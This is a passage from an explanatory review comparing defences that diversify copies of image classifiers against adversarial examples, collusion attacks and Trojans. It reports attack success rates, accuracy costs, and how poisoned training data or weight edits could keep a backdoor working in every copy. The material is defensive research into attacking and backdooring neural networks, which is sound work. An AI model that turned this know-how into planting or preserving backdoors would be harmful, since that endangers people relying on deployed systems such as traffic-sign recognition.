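If the top two scores are 0.95 and 0.03 and the attractor's scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, the weight limit is (0.95 − 0.03) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.15. At that weight, in the worst case, the top class gets 0.95 + 1.15 × 0.1 = 1.065 and the second class gets 0.03 + 1.15 × 0.9 = 1.065, so they tie. Any smaller weight leaves the answer unchanged.

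On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 95.1%, slightly better than with fixed attractors. The success rate of a collusion attack based on DeepFool levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies. A second attack, which required the image to fool every captured copy at each step, could not handle that many, so Zhang and colleagues tested it with at most ten copies for CIFAR-10 and eight for traffic signs. They could not tell whether its success rate was levelling off or still slowly rising.

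Adaptive attractors also seemed to make attacks on the attacker's own copy harder. HopSkipJump succeeded in 44.3% of cases on CIFAR-10 with adaptive attractors, compared with 97.5% with fixed ones. But part of the drop may come from the new test's limit on the size of the change. The figures for fixed attractors are identical to those from the first tests, for which the team mentioned no such limit.

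The attractor's strength changes as the attacker alters the image, so the attacker's search may go in circles. This is a more general reason for caution, because Abdelnabi and Fritz recount how other researchers broke several defences that made gradients hard to follow, for instance by replacing the awkward operation with a smooth approximation. Adding attractors also leaves the original network's weaknesses in place. Zhang and colleagues assume in one of their simulations that an input from the original's weak regions fools every copy.

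Copies can resist transferred attacks better when each has different weaknesses. Abdelnabi and Fritz tested an attacker who had captured three of their four copies. PGD attacks on the combined scores of those three reduced their accuracy to almost zero, but the fourth copy still classified 96.9% and 98.4% of the attacked images correctly in the two combinations they list.

Ding and colleagues got a much worse result on the same photographs. Attacks built on seven leaked versions fooled the eighth in 75.2% of cases, compared with an average of 19% for attacks built on one version and tested on another. Their theory for linear classifiers also predicts that transfer rises as versions are added, because later versions in the sequence have larger attackable regions that overlap more with those of the leaked ones. In an example they calculated, the upper limit on transfer was 0% for two versions,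 17% for four and 40% for eight.

Two differences probably explain much of the gap between these results. Abdelnabi and Fritz trained all their copies at the same time to resist one another, whereas a new version has to avoid the weaknesses of models that the attacker already holds. The number of captured models also differed, with seven in one case and three in the other. An input filter that recognises attacks built on earlier versions reduced the 75.2% to 22.5%, so much of the protection in a long sequence of versions came from detecting attacks.

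### Different networks that vote

Andreina and colleagues made networks differ in almost everything the trainer can choose. Each network had its own part of the training data, and could have its own architecture, training algorithm and schedule for lowering the learning rate. The system classified each image by averaging the probabilities from three, five or seven of these networks, rather than putting each network on a separate device.

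Against Common Weakness, a recent attack designed to transfer, the team reports gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of up to 33.6% and 41.2%, with losses in clean accuracy of at most 1.1% to 13.5%. It is unclear from their summary whether these are percentage points or relative changes. Either way, the largest loss is much larger than in the other studies. One likely reason is that each network was trained on only a third, a fifth or a seventh of the data.

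A manufacturer could train every network on all the data and install each on a different part of the fleet. The results suggest that a mix of architectures and training methods might then reduce transfer, but they don't show by how much. In a vote, an attack has to mislead enough networks at once, but on a device with a single network it only has to mislead that one.

### What the difference costs

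The table compares the methods by their cost in clean accuracy, in percentage points unless it says otherwise.

| Method | What differs | New training for each copy? | Number tested | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret keys | Permitted neuron outputs and channel scaling | Yes | 2 in the main test | Not shown |
| Joint training against transfer | The changes to an image that fool each copy | Yes, all together | Up to 8 | 0 to 0.6 |
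| Permuted scores | How the final scores combine | No | 10 per original | 2.3 (CIFAR-10), 0.7 (signs) |
| Fixed attractors | An added component with secret patterns | No | 10 per original | 1.8 (CIFAR-10), 0.5 (signs) |
| Adaptive attractors | The same, with varying strength | No | Up to 40 in a collusion attack | 1.2 (CIFAR-10), 0.4 (signs) |
| Hidden training images | Training data | Yes | 50, of which 8 in sequence | 0.7 (CIFAR-10), 0.3 (faces); a gain of 1.8 on skin cancer |
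| Voting networks | Data, architecture and training method | Yes | Up to 7 together | 1.1% to 13.5% |

Only the methods that rewrite the scores could plausibly make enough copies for a million devices, and on CIFAR-10 they lose more accuracy than joint training or hidden images. A loss of 1.8 points means that 180 fewer of the 10,000 test photographs are classified correctly. Karam and Olney wanted no loss, so they would have rejected most of these methods, although their standard was easier to meet on digits.

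The table leaves out transfer rates because the teams used attacks of very different strength. The rate was 3.7% for attractors under the boundary attack and 19% for hidden images under PGD, but this doesn't show that attractors protect better.

### Would a difference in function stop a Trojan?

An adversarial example exploits an error that a network happens to make, and two networks can make different errors while doing the same job. But a Trojan's trigger works because an attacker trained the network to respond to it, so making the copies' errors differ won't necessarily change that response.

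The rewritten copies are the clearest example of a Trojan being preserved. Suppose the original model contains a Trojan that gives a triggered image a score of 0.98 for "bird" and 0.02 for "car". In a copy that adds 80% of the bird score to "car", "car" rises to about 0.80 and "bird" still wins. Adaptive attractors also preserve the Trojan, because their weight is always too low to change a confident answer. This limit protects clean accuracy, but it also preserves confident answers that an attacker planted.

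Rewritten copies don't protect against a malicious update either, if the attacker can write to the weights. They all contain the same original network, so a change to its weights has the same effect in each. Karam and Olney's mutated copies differ more in this respect, and an XOR update at least picks up random errors on them.

Training the networks separately would probably stop a malicious update made for one from working on the others, because their weights would be unrelated. Reordering the units does much the same with less computation, so the differences in function that separate training also produces give no extra protection against such updates.

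If the attacker has poisoned the training data, retraining does not help. All the copies learn from the same stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit", and the training rewards them for giving that answer. Joint training penalises a copy when an attack on another copy raises the first copy's loss, but on a poisoned image a copy's loss is low when it gives the attacker's label. The classification part of the training therefore encourages all the copies to learn the same Trojan.

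An owner can make each version of a network different by training it on different hidden images. These are artificial pictures, unrelated to the task, that the owner labels as members of a chosen class, much as an attacker would label poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues' networks learned their hidden images and lost only 0.7 points of clean accuracy. If the training data for every version also contained the same poisoned images, each version would probably learn those too.

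The detector in a keyed network may also fail to detect a poisoned trigger. Training penalises unusual outputs on every training image, so the network learns to process the poisoned ones within the permitted range. The detector is more likely to catch a Trojan added after training. Gu and colleagues found neurons that became active only when the sticker was in the picture, and a Trojan added later that works this way might exceed the key's limit. But an attacker who can alter the weights could retrain the network with the same limit or disable the alarm.

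Making copies differ in function is more promising against attackers who do not teach the network a trigger from scratch. In some bit-flip attacks, for example, the attacker looks for a trigger that the captured copy is already sensitive to. The resulting Trojan is partly an adversarial example, and a separately trained copy may lack that sensitivity. The same bits would also have a different role in that copy, so an experiment would have to separate the two effects.
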